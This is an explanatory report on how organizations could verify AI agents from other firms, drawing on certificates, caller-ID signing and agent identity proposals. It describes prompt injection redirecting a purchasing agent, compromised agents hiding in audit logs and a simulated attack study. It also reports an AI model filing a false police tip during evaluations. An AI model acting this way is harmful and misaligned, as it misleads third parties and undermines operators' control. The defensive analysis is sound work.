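# What past trust infrastructures predict about verifying AI agents across organizations

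## Verifying an agent from another organization

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions for a person or an organization. When one organization's agent contacts another organization, the recipient must find out who it is dealing with before it can safely act on what the agent sends. Earlier forms of this problem arose with websites, email and employees using other companies' systems. Engineers addressed them with trust infrastructures, which combine cryptographic keys, signed statements and rules so that strangers can check each other's claims.

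Suppose a manufacturer needs 5,000 valve housings. Its purchasing agent finds a supplier the manufacturer has never bought from and sends an order worth $40,000. The supplier has to buy metal and book machine time before it sees any money, so it first needs to establish:

- who operates the agent, meaning which organization runs it and answers for it;
- what the agent may commit that organization to, in parts, quantities and prices;
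- whether the agent's credential, a signed statement about who it is or what it may do, is still valid;
- whom to hold responsible if the order turns out to be a mistake or a fraud.

Establishing who is responsible for an agent's actions takes records as well as names. The Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition told NIST, the US standards agency, that they want organizations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent exceeds its authority, and to separate what a human intended from what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

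*Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from CCTI, a research centre launched in November 2026 with a £2.4 million UK government grant, begins with nearly the same situation from the point of view of the buyer, the manufacturer. An unknown supplier's agent claims that the supplier's parts meet the specification, its carbon footprint is low and its finances are sound. The manufacturer's agent cannot check any of this because the records are confidential. These claims are harder to verify than the supplier's identity, but identity comes first because a claim is worth little if nobody will answer for it.

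### Keys, signatures and certificates

Online systems for checking strangers mostly rest on digital signatures. The manufacturer's software generates two matching keys, which are very large numbers. The manufacturer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. To sign an order *m*, the agent's software runs a signing function on *m* and the private key *sk*, which yields a signature *s*. The supplier then runs a checking function on the order, the signature and the public key *pk*:

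*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*)

Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*) = accept or reject

The check passes only if the signature was made with the matching private key, *sk*, and the order is unaltered. If someone changes 5,000 housings to 50,000 in transit, the check fails. Nobody without *sk* can feasibly compute a signature that passes for a new order, even after collecting thousands of earlier signatures.

An eavesdropper could still copy a signed order and send it again next week. To prevent this, the supplier can send a fresh random number for the agent to sign along with the order, which requires the private key at that moment. Many agents use weaker credentials. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes the common practice of giving agents long-lived API keys and bearer tokens, which are strings of characters that let anyone who presents them use a service. People often leave these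 strings unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Signatures also leave limited evidence. A signed record commits the signer to its accuracy, which is what a supplier needs in a later dispute. But *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's government, notes that a signed record does not prove that the recorded action took place.

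The supplier still doesn't know whose key it is looking at. A valid signature shows that the order came from whoever holds a certain private key, but a fraudster can generate a key pair in under a second and claim that it belongs to the manufacturer. To address this, an issuer checks that the manufacturer controls the key, then signs a certificate, a short document containing the manufacturer's name, its public key and an expiry date. The supplier, known as the relying party, receives the certificate and decides whether to accept it.

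To check the issuer's signature, the supplier needs the issuer's public key and must know that the key is genuine. Another issuer could vouch for it, and so on up a chain, but the chain must end at a key the supplier accepts without further proof, called a trust anchor. Most software comes with trust anchors preinstalled, so most relying parties have never chosen theirs. A system's root of trust consists of its trust anchors and whoever chooses them.

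### Authentication and authorization

Authentication establishes who is at the other end, and authorization establishes what that party may do. A supplier can use a certificate in the manufacturer's name to confirm whom an agent represents and still not know whether the agent may spend $40,000.

Authorization can fail even when every signature is valid. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lets its procurement agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a multi-day negotiation, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal for more than $10,000. The seller has no reason to suspect anything, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before committing would have caught the error,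 and a cooling-off period might have too.

In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources and judged authentication the most mature function in agent identity. They found that existing standards cover authorization only in simple cases. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well but does not extend to chains of delegations.

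### Who vouches for a stranger's key

Certificate authorities (CAs) are organizations that sign certificates binding names to public keys, mostly for websites. The makers of browsers and operating systems choose which CAs their software accepts, and that choice applies to everyone who uses the software. Under this system, the supplier would accept the purchasing agent's key because a CA had bound it to the manufacturer's domain name.

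PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an encryption program released in 1991 and used mainly for email. It has no central issuer of keys, so users vouch for each other's keys by signing them, which creates a network called the web of trust. To check the manufacturer's key, the supplier would look for someone it already trusts who has signed it.

Federated identity depends on organizations agreeing to accept each other's statements about their users. When an employee signs in at her own company, its identity provider signs a statement that the partner company's system accepts, so the partner never handles her password. The manufacturer could vouch for its agent in the same way if it already had an agreement with the supplier, but it has none.

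### How agents differ from websites and people

A company may keep one website for twenty years but start a purchasing agent for a single order and shut it down an hour later, or run many copies at once. Otsuka and colleagues note that one agent configuration can run as thousands of simultaneous instances, and that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without some tie to hardware. They cite an industry analysis that found 144 non-human identities for every human one in company systems, a count that includes more than AI agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. Vetting each agent by hand looks unworkable at this scale. Agents' short lives also weaken deterrence, because an agent that cheats one supplier can approach the next under a new name unless its credential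 can be traced to its operator.

The purchasing agent may also delegate price comparison to one agent and shipping to another, perhaps at different companies. Otsuka and colleagues hold that each hand-off must narrow the authority. When the shipping agent contacts the supplier, the supplier would have to trace that authority back to a person or organization with legal standing. No deployed standard does this across several hand-offs. Employees delegate too, but more slowly, and usually to someone a business partner can phone.

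An agent's behaviour can change while its signing key stays the same. In an attack called prompt injection, someone can plant instructions in a web page that the purchasing agent reads and make it order ten times as much. The order will still carry a valid signature. Enterprise Security Tech's account of guidance for companies that deploy agents describes compromised agents that approve payments or modify contracts while appearing legitimate in audit logs. Even without an attacker, a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

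Credentials have never guaranteed honesty. Dishonest shops can have valid website certificates, and people with valid badges commit fraud. The new risk with agents seems to be that they read text from strangers as part of their ordinary work, and any of that text may change what they do next. Attestation, which is signed evidence of the software or model that is running, helps only in part, because instructions planted in the text can change an agent's behavior without changing its software or model.

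The receiving end also differs from the web. A browser checks a site's certificate, warns or blocks the visitor when the check fails, and gets new rules from its maker through updates, so a handful of companies can enforce a policy across billions of devices. The supplier has only whatever order-processing software it runs, and nobody outside the firm can make that software check a credential or stop accepting credentials from a bad issuer. Otsuka and colleagues also found that the products on sale use incompatible credential formats and trust anchors.

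### Old problem or new one

People disagree about how far these differences call for new infrastructure. NIST regards most of the problems as familiar. People share their passwords with agents, companies grant overly broad access, and users who face constant approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. If the manufacturer's purchasing manager lends the agent her login, the supplier cannot tell which of them placed the order. Sharing credentials appears to be widespread. According to industry figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

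NIST proposes building on existing standards and giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. Otsuka and colleagues instead want infrastructure for agents to be designed from first principles, and reject the idea that it can come from extending what people built for humans.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate SPIFFE, an existing system that issues short-lived credentials to running programs, as ready for production use, and NIST concedes that current standards will need to evolve. Both accounts are compatible with the view that authentication carries over fairly well from earlier systems, but that those systems offer less guidance on delegation and changing behaviour. NIST's advice is strongest for agents inside an enterprise. NIST acknowledges that a company has little or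 no control over the identity of agents that consumers bring to it, and a supplier dealing with an unknown buyer's purchasing agent is in much the same position.

### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance the interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organization deploys every agent, for example when the manufacturer's purchasing agent asks its inventory agent how many housings are in stock. Trust comes from provenance, since the company knows where both agents came from.

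Under *federated governance*, several organizations accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or adopt from a mediating party. For example, if the manufacturer and the supplier trade on the same marketplace, its owner can vouch for each to the other and settle disputes.

In *open environments*, no central body governs both sides, and each distrusts the other by default. The order to an unknown supplier belongs here, unless the two firms find that they already belong to the same framework. A company chooses which tier to operate in, whatever its technical ability, and it can refuse to let its agents deal with strangers at all.

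So far most companies seem to be declining to deal with other organizations' agents. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found mainly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones. Payment systems have gone further. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase in place of the cardholder. Reid and colleagues list it among open-environment deployments, but it looks closer to federated governance because the merchant and the banks have all signed up to the card network's rules. There is therefore little direct evidence about agents that do business with complete strangers, so this report has to rely more on the record of older systems.

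Reid and colleagues found that open environments do not yet have a widely trusted public infrastructure for agent identity. The technical standards are mature, but there is no issuer whose credentials relying parties would broadly accept. Their closest analogue is Let's Encrypt, a free, automated certificate authority that became near-universal for websites. They see no single party with the standing or the funding model to build an equivalent for agents.

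That was in August 2026, and the finding still appears to hold in December, although several groups are now trying. In November, with support from 11 organizations, the Linux Foundation (2026) took in Agent Name Service, an open standard that builds on website certificates and the domain name system. The standard's specifications are still drafts. The illustration in Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* shows an agent with a domain name, a current registration and proof that it holds its key. That would answer the supplier's questions about identity and validity, but not about spending authority. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes rival proposals based on domain names and the commercial interests of the domain companies behind them.

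Governments are at an early stage too. In August, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, acknowledged that federal agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). NIST was still asking what companies use agents for in its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). There is no lack of interest, though, as the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

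### What would count as success

A fairer test of a trust infrastructure is whether people adopt it, detect its failures and can recover from them. Preventing every false credential is unrealistic, because issuers make mistakes and attackers break into their systems.

For credentials to be adopted, operators must obtain them, and relying parties must check them and turn away agents that fail the check. Each side has reason to wait for the other. A supplier that refuses agents without credentials loses orders while few agents carry them, and an operator gains little from a credential that nobody checks.

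Detection concerns how long a false credential circulates before someone notices, and who can notice. If an issuer wrongly certifies a fraudster's key under the manufacturer's name, the manufacturer would recognise the error at once if it saw the certificate. But the fraudster shows the certificate only to the supplier, who cannot tell that it is false.

Recovery lasts from the discovery of a bad credential until the last relying party stops accepting it, and it harms honest parties along the way. If an issuer's private key leaks, every credential it has signed becomes suspect, including the real purchasing agent's. The more firms depend on that issuer, the more legitimate orders fail when suppliers stop accepting its credentials, and the more tempted suppliers are to delay.

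## What a credential proves and what it leaves open

Suppose the purchasing agent's order reaches the supplier with a valid credential. The supplier then knows that some issuer signed some statement, and what it can safely conclude depends on the statement. People often run five claims together:

- control of a key: the sender of the order holds a particular private key;
- the operator's legal identity: that key belongs to the manufacturer, a company the supplier could invoice or sue;
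- delegated authority: the manufacturer has allowed this agent to buy these housings at this price;
- the running software: the agent is using the model, tools and instructions that the manufacturer approved;
- good conduct: the agent will order what the manufacturer needs, and the manufacturer will pay.

Each kind of credential supports only some of these.

| Credential | What it can support | What it leaves open |
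|---|---|---|
| API key or bearer token | The sender has a copy of a secret string | Who else has a copy, and all five claims |
| Signature from an uncertified key | Control of a key | Whose key it is |
| Domain-validated certificate | The key holder controls a domain name | Which company is behind the domain |
| Extended Validation certificate | The legal identity of the company behind the domain | Authority, software, conduct |
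| SPIFFE credential | Which running process holds the key | What that process will do next |
| Delegation token | Authority, within a scope and until an expiry date | Software, conduct |
| Attestation report | The model, tools and instructions in use, if the machine reports honestly | Whether the approved software behaves well |

Nothing in the table supports a claim that an agent will behave well, because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They also warn against mistaking descriptions for credentials. A model card is a developer's description of a model's training data and test results, and it gives the supplier no cryptographic assurance that the agent runs that model.

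### Who is using the key

A valid signature shows that someone or something used the private key, not that the key's owner intended it to be used. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, an early critique of public-key infrastructure, Ellison and Schneier (2000) pointed out that most people kept their keys on ordinary computers, where a virus could use them. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant device doesn't fully solve this, because an infected computer can still send the device the wrong document to sign.

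"Ten Risks of PKI" is especially critical of digital signature laws in Utah and Washington. Under those laws, once an approved certificate authority had certified someone's key, that person was legally responsible for whatever the key signed, no matter who used it. Under credit card rules for mail and telephone orders, by contrast, a customer could dispute a charge, and the merchant then had to prove that the customer had made the purchase.

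If a prompt injection inflated the purchasing agent's order, the manufacturer would be in the position Ellison and Schneier described. Whether the manufacturer has to pay would depend on contract law and any terms the two firms have agreed, not on the signature alone.

### Company names and Extended Validation

Extended Validation (EV) certificates were a long-running attempt to establish the second claim on the web. To get an ordinary certificate, a website owner only has to show control of a domain name. An EV issuer also checks the legal entity behind the site, and the certificate includes the entity's name, jurisdiction and registration number. Browsers used to display the company name beside the web address.

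The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for these certificates. Under the current version, *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, which took effect in August 2026, an EV certificate covers only a company's identity. It does not assure that the company is actively doing business, obeys the law, deals honestly or is "safe" to do business with.

In 2017 the researcher Ian Carroll showed that the identity could mislead too. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an EV certificate for it. The payment processor Stripe is a different company, incorporated in Delaware. Willison (2017), in *12th December 2017*, put the cost at $100 for the company and $77 for the certificate, and Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018) quotes Carroll as having spent less than an hour on the process. Apple's Safari browser made the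 problem worse by showing the company name in place of the web address, so an attacker would not have needed a convincing domain.

Every fact in Carroll's certificate was true. DigiCert (2018), a competing certificate authority, acknowledged that the request was legitimate under the EV rules because Carroll's company was properly registered and had a verifiable telephone number and address. The issuer, Comodo CA, revoked the certificate in March 2018, citing rules against misleading certificates, then apologized. According to Sectigo's *On Comodo CA's Recent Revocation of an SSL Certificate for Kentucky-based Stripe* (2018), management concluded that Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone and that Comodo's policy had not anticipated such a case.

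Ellison and Schneier had described the underlying problem 17 years earlier. Suppose you receive a certificate for John Robinson. You may know only one John Robinson, but the CA may know many. It can add details to tell them apart in its own records, but those details help you only if you already know which ones belong to your friend. Ellison and Schneier traced our reliance on names to childhood, when we know so few people that names identify them well. They also observed that CAs certify names over which others have authority. Business registers, for example, are the authorities on company names, and a CA can only copy from them.

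Showing users the name also seemed to have little effect on what they did. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google staff, compared two randomly chosen groups, each 1% of the users of Chrome's standard release, over two weeks in January 2019. One group saw the EV indicator, which included the name, and the other saw only a padlock. Users in both groups submitted forms on about 43.5% of visits to EV pages, and they accepted the browser's offer to fill in a saved credit card at nearly the same rate (55.5% with the indicator, 55.9% without). Those who saw the indicator opened the panel of site information more often, perhaps by clicking on it accidentally. One of the 20 most-visited EV sites had somewhat fewer visits from users without the indicator.

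The same researchers then tested Carroll's attack in a survey of 1,242 people in the US and the UK. Participants saw a login page for PayPal or HSBC, and some saw a wrong country code, such as Russia's, beside the company name. The wrong code made no significant difference to how comfortable they felt logging in. At most 8% of any group mentioned that the country code looked odd.

The field experiment covered users of genuine sites, so it can't show how people would react to a missing company name on a site with an obviously wrong address. The developers of Chromium, the project behind Chrome, conceded that no single study had shown the indicator to be completely ineffective. They still moved the company name into a panel behind the padlock in Chrome 77, because the indicator took up space, could display confusing names and did not seem to protect users. Firefox did the same in version 70.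 *Intent to Ship* (Hofmann, 2019), Firefox's announcement of the change, noted that 18 months after the Stripe demonstration nobody had identified a fix for colliding names. The PKI Consortium's *Why Are You Removing Website Identity, Google and Mozilla?* (2019) called the removal a mistake, arguing that consumers can't protect their privacy without knowing who is asking for their passwords and card numbers.

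Only part of this failure seems likely to recur with agents. People overlooked the indicator, but order-processing software can check every field of every certificate. It can also compare registration numbers and jurisdictions, which a shopper would never do and which distinguish the Kentucky company from the Delaware one. Software that compares only names would be fooled as easily as people were. For a first order, the supplier has no earlier record to compare with, so it would have to look up the registration number in a company register and decide whether to give the firm credit.

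### Signed phone calls

US telephone networks illustrate the difference between authenticating a caller and vouching for one. For years, fraudsters could make almost any number appear on the recipient's phone. Since mid-2021, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has required most large carriers to use a framework called STIR/SHAKEN to sign caller ID information on calls carried over internet-based networks.

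The carrier where a call starts signs a short message containing the calling number, the number dialled, the time and a grade. A grade of A means the carrier knows the customer and has established their right to use the number. B means it knows the customer but hasn't established that right, and C means only that it knows where the call entered its network. The receiving carrier checks the signature against a certificate, much as a browser does.

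The grade covers the number, not the purpose of the call. A fraudster who legitimately rents a number can get an A on calls that impersonate a bank. The grade also depends on how carefully the carrier checks. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed someone else's number, but the carrier, Lingo Telecom, had signed them with an A. Lingo later agreed to pay $1 million to settle the FCC's case.

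Agent credentials could fail in both of these ways. With the rented number, the signed statement is true, but the recipient reads too much into it. In New Hampshire, the statement was false because the signer had not done the checking implied by the grade it gave. Better verification would have prevented only the New Hampshire failure. Signing still helped there because it tied the calls to a carrier that regulators could penalize.

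### What agent proposals put into credentials

Several proposals for agents would add more facts to the credential itself. One of the most detailed, *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), would add fields for agents to X.509, the standard format for website certificates. Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, submitted it as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can make such a submission, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. The July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

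A certificate under this profile would include:

- the organization that owns the agent and is accountable for it;
- a trust level from 0 to 4, where level 0 permits only reading, level 3 permits purchases, and level 4 covers large payments and irreversible actions, each of which needs a person's approval;
- a list of capabilities, such as *approve_po* for approving purchase orders;
- optionally, a limit on how many times the agent's authority can pass from one agent to another;
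- optionally, the address of a "kill switch" that stops the agent.

If an agent creates a second agent, the new one may have no more authority than its parent. Writing *L* for the trust level, *C* for the set of capabilities and *d* for the remaining delegation depth, the rules are:

*L*(child) ≤ *L*(parent)

*C*(child) ⊆ *C*(parent)

*d*(child) < *d*(parent)

The last rule guarantees that delegation chains end. A purchasing agent with a depth of 1 could create a shipping agent, but the shipping agent could not delegate to anyone.

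The manufacturer's agent could carry a certificate like the one in Sharif's example, which is issued to a procurement bot for one year. The supplier would learn less from it than the fields suggest. The new fields include no spending limit, so *approve_po* covers both a $400 order and a $40,000 order. The CA has to check that the listed capabilities are in the right format, but not that they are correct. If the list is empty, only the trust level restricts the agent, although Sharif advises against using an empty list in production. Older software that doesn't recognise the new fields will accept the certificate and ignore them.

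Sharif tells relying parties not to believe another organization's trust levels or capabilities unless they have specifically configured their systems to do so. This is sensible, since otherwise any operator could arrange a high trust level for its own agents. But it means the supplier in a first order between two unconnected firms should disregard most of what the profile adds. The supplier would be left with the owner's name, which the certificate authority should verify using existing procedures, including Extended Validation.

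Another approach keeps authority in a separate credential. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth 2.0. According to Nguyen and Husain's *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the proposal lets a user grant an agent limited, revocable authority with a clear chain of accountability. The grant is a signed token with a scope and an expiry date, so an agent receiving a task can check what the sender was entitled to delegate.

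The manufacturer could sign a token allowing the holder of the agent's key to spend up to $40,000 on valve housings before Friday. That is much closer to what the supplier needs to know than a trust level of 3. The supplier would still need a reason to accept the manufacturer's key, and some assurance that whoever approved the token had the authority to commit the company.

### Changeable facts in certificates

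There is a reasonable case for putting a trust level in a certificate. The supplier can read everything from one document, and an agent can't raise its own level without breaking the issuer's signature. A shared format would help with the incompatibility of credentials now on sale. Sharif treats the level as a maximum, so an operator can impose a lower limit at any time without replacing the certificate. For agents that perform a single task, the draft recommends certificates lasting 1 to 24 hours, so the facts in them have little time to become outdated.

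The supplier can see the maximum but not the lower limit. The procurement agent described earlier closed a deal on a $20,000 limit after someone had corrected it to $10,000. A certificate issued before the correction would have supported the agent's mistake, and persistent agents could hold their certificates for up to a year. Sharif proposes that relying parties check with the issuer at every interaction whether the certificate is still valid. But a supplier that has to check online every time loses much of the convenience of having the facts in the certificate, and might as well ask the manufacturer for the current limit.

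Agent certificates could also expose private information about a company. Sharif wants CAs to publish them in public logs, where competitors could count the company's agents and see what they are allowed to do. Sharif suggests that companies use vague capability names to reveal less, but those names would also be less useful to suppliers.

Nguyen and Husain's own design is more minimal. Its certificates contain only fields that some check uses: the agent's identifier, organization, role, issuer, validity period and signature. Facts that rarely change go in the certificate, and spending authority goes in a short-lived token. This division seems better for dealings between strangers. Trust levels look more useful inside a single company or marketplace, where everyone has agreed on what level 3 means.

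### Attestation and the Agent Trust Infrastructure experiment

None of the credentials described so far would reveal that someone had replaced the purchasing agent's model. The new model would use the same key, and the certificate and spending token would remain valid. Attestation addresses this by comparing the running software with a record of what the operator approved.

Nguyen and Husain tested how much attestation and other checks contribute. They simulated a federation of eight universities, each with its own CA and five agents for tasks such as admissions and student records, but the attacks involved only two of the universities. They ran 14 attack scenarios, each with a planned 75 trials (five language models, five wordings and three repetitions). A panel of five models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

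They began with no defences and added four layers of checks one at a time. The identity layer required a signature from the agent's key. The trust layer checked the certificate's issuer and expiry date, and whether the partner organization had been cut off. The attestation layer compared the model, a tool and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) with approved versions. The policy layer applied rules each time an agent tried to read or write data. A fifth layer kept a signed log but blocked nothing.

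The table shows the percentage of attacks stopped in selected scenarios as each layer joined the previous ones.

| Attack | No defence | + Identity | + Trust | + Attestation | + Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Compromised partner organization | 37 | 37 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapped model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Tampered tool | 79 | 77 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
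| Repeated transaction | 15 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 75 |
| Unauthorized change to another organization's records | 15 | 19 | 13 | 16 | 71 |
| Prompt injection | 51 | 53 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| All 14 scenarios | 43 | 49 | 61 | 76 | 84 |

The swapped model passed every identity check, and only attestation detected it. It did its assigned task, so there was no suspicious request for a model to refuse. Attestation also stopped every attempt to run an agent with an altered system prompt, compared with 27% of attempts without defences. The success rate on normal tasks was about the same with all the checks on (92%) as with none (91%), and the checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

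The overall rise from 43% to 84% should be interpreted cautiously. For three scenarios, Nguyen and Husain ran only the baseline and the step that should stop the attack, and inferred the other figures. On the 11 scenarios they ran in full, the rise was from 40% to 80%. Four of the five judges were also models being tested. The totals also depend on the choice of attacks, and a list with more prompt injections would have produced a smaller gain.

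One scenario shows the gap between identity and authority. An agent at the first university told the second university to mark a student as graduated in its own records. The request passed the identity, trust and attestation checks, and the policy layer refused it only when the second university's agent tried to save the change. The policy layer applied a blanket rule that no organization could cause a change in another's data. A supplier could not use this rule, because accepting an outside order means writing it into the supplier's own system. The supplier would need something like the delegation tokens, which the simulation left out.

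The larger limitation is that the whole federation ran in a single process on one computer, where the attestation check had direct access to the software it was examining. The check also examined the agent answering a request, whereas the supplier wants to know about the agent making it. The researchers have separately released software that lets a receiver check the caller, but it didn't produce the results. That software also relies on a report from the caller's own machine, which an attacker who controls the machine can falsify. Special hardware that signs the measurements in such a report would make falsification harder, but the prototype doesn't use it.

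The simulation tested revocation by cutting off an entire partner organization. It did not test withdrawing a single agent's certificate, notifying other organizations of the withdrawal, or how long recovery takes. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that the five claims need separate checks, but weak evidence of how well those checks would work between real companies.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect swapped models without special hardware. The method would track an agent's performance over time and flag behaviour inconsistent with the declared model, in addition to using a fingerprint of the model, a cryptographic identity and a record of delegation. Tracking would be of limited use to a supplier receiving a first order, because the supplier has no history of its own to compare with. It also would not show whether the operator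 intends to pay, since a model can behave exactly as declared either way.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. This happened in July, when Anthropic itself was the operator. The tip went to spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident unacceptable.

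A verified operator name would mainly have reduced the delay, because anyone who looked at the tip would have known that it came from an AI agent and which company to call. The name would not have made the tip true, and if it belonged to a well-known AI company, it might even have given the tip some credibility. Attestation could have confirmed that the sender was a genuine Claude model, but this would have added little because the tip would still have been false.

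Even the name helps only if the agent presents it. An agent that fills in a web form can look like any other visitor, and a police tip line can't easily reject unsigned messages without also turning away witnesses who want to stay anonymous. A supplier, however, can refuse orders that arrive without a spending token. For the tip line, the operator probably had the more effective control. After finding this and other unintended actions, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

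## Certificate authorities and trust anchors

A supplier that refuses unsigned orders still has to decide whose signatures to accept. On the web, billions of people leave that decision to the web PKI (public-key infrastructure), the system of certificate authorities (CAs), browsers and rules behind website certificates. That makes it an obvious candidate for verifying AI agents.

### How a browser checks a certificate chain

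Suppose the purchasing agent connects to the supplier's ordering site, at orders.supplier.example. Its software checks the site much as a browser would. The site sends its own certificate, which an intermediate CA has signed, and the intermediate's certificate, which a root CA has signed. The agent's software then:

1. confirms that the site's certificate contains the name orders.supplier.example, has not expired and is meant for identifying servers;
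2. verifies the signature on the site's certificate with the intermediate's public key, and confirms that the intermediate may issue certificates;
3. finds the root's public key among its own trust anchors, and uses it to verify the signature on the intermediate's certificate;
4. verifies, with the site's public key, a signature that the site has just made on data from this connection.

Steps 2 to 4 use the checking function described earlier:

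Verify(*pk*(intermediate), site's certificate, *s*₁) = accept

Verify(*pk*(root), intermediate's certificate, *s*₂) = accept

Verify(*pk*(site), connection data, *s*₃) = accept

Step 4 is necessary because certificates are public. An impostor could copy the site's certificate but not its private key. Browsers also check for withdrawn and unlogged certificates.

A browser gets the root's public key from a root store, a collection of certificates that ships with the browser or operating system. A root CA signs its own certificate, which proves nothing to an outsider, so the browser accepts the root only because the store's maintainer included it. CAs keep their private root keys offline and do their daily signing with intermediate CA keys, which they can replace without updating every device.

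### How a CA checks control of a domain

Ryan Hurst, a security practitioner, recounts on his blog Unmitigated Risk how CAs checked control of a domain in the early years of the web. They emailed a challenge to an address such as webmaster@ or admin@ at the domain and issued the certificate if someone replied. Over time, many of those addresses were routed to outsourcers, ticketing systems or forgotten shared mailboxes, so a reply was weak evidence of who ran the domain.

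Software can now handle the whole process of getting a certificate through a protocol called ACME (Automatic Certificate Management Environment). In the simplest ACME check, HTTP-01, the website's software requests a certificate and the certificate authority (CA) replies with a random token. The software puts the token in a file at a fixed address on the site. The CA then fetches the file and issues the certificate if the contents are correct.

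In other ACME checks, the applicant puts the token in the domain's DNS (domain name system) records or answers the CA through a specially configured encrypted connection. A newer method, DNS-PERSIST-01, uses a standing DNS record that authorizes one account at one CA, so the applicant doesn't have to edit DNS at every renewal.

HTTP-01 tests control of a web server at one moment. An attacker who controls the server for ten minutes can pass even if the CA follows its rules. The check also runs over an unencrypted connection, since the applicant may not have a certificate yet. Hurst expects HTTP-01 to survive anyway, partly because the web team in a large company can add a file to the server without asking the people who run DNS or the network.

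### Any trusted CA can sign for any name

The main structural weakness of the web PKI is that nearly every CA in a root store can issue certificates for any domain. The supplier may get its certificates from DigiCert, but the purchasing agent's software would also accept one for orders.supplier.example from a CA the supplier has never heard of. To exploit this, an attacker needs a false certificate and a way to divert the connection, such as tampering with DNS. In 2011, attackers obtained hundreds of false certificates from the Dutch CA DigiNotar.

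In October 2026 a researcher signed a test message with the private key of each of eight intermediate CAs at eMudhra, an Indian company, showing that the keys had leaked. Anyone with one of those keys could impersonate any website, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). eMudhra is not among the 12 CAs listed in W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026), so nearly all the websites at risk were presumably customers of other CAs.

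A short calculation shows how the risk grows with the number of CAs. Suppose each of *n* CAs has a probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The probability that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one is compromised is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 100 CAs and a yearly probability of 0.1% each:

*P* = 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

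If each of 100 certificate authorities (CAs) had an independent 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year, a single CA would go a thousand years between compromises on average, but the whole system would suffer one about every ten years. The 0.1% is illustrative, but 100 is a realistic number of CAs. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2022) reports 55 organizations in Mozilla's store, 59 in Apple's and 133 in Microsoft's. At the same 0.1% rate, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would be 5.4% for Mozilla's store and 12.5% for Microsoft's.

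The independence assumption is doubtful because CAs share software, hosting companies and auditors. But dependence can't raise the probability of at least one failure above *n* × *p*, which is 10% here. Shared flaws would probably lower that probability below 9.5%, but more CAs would then fail together.

The assumption that all CAs are equally secure matters more. If just one of the 100 had a 5% yearly chance of compromise, the chance of at least one compromise in a year would rise to about 14%. Hurst, writing about the small Croatian CA Fina, similarly argues that an attacker only needs to find a small CA with poor controls that some widely used software still trusts, rather than break into a major one.

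Many of the extra CAs seem to bring little benefit. Purushothaman and colleagues found 69 organizations in Microsoft's store that were in neither Apple's nor Mozilla's. Only 26 of about 585,000 trusted certificates in a database of public scans and logs depended on Microsoft's store alone. The database would miss certificates that companies use on private networks, so the true number may be higher.

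### Name constraints

A *name constraint* is a field in a CA's certificate that limits the domains for which the CA may sign. Software that enforces the constraint rejects certificates for any other domain. Suppose 97 of the 100 CAs could sign only for domains in their own countries, and the supplier is in none of those countries. Only the other three CAs could then issue a certificate for the supplier, and the yearly chance that at least one of them is compromised is 1 − 0.999^3, or about 0.3%. The chance that at least one of the 100 is compromised would still be 9.5%, but most compromises would not threaten the supplier.

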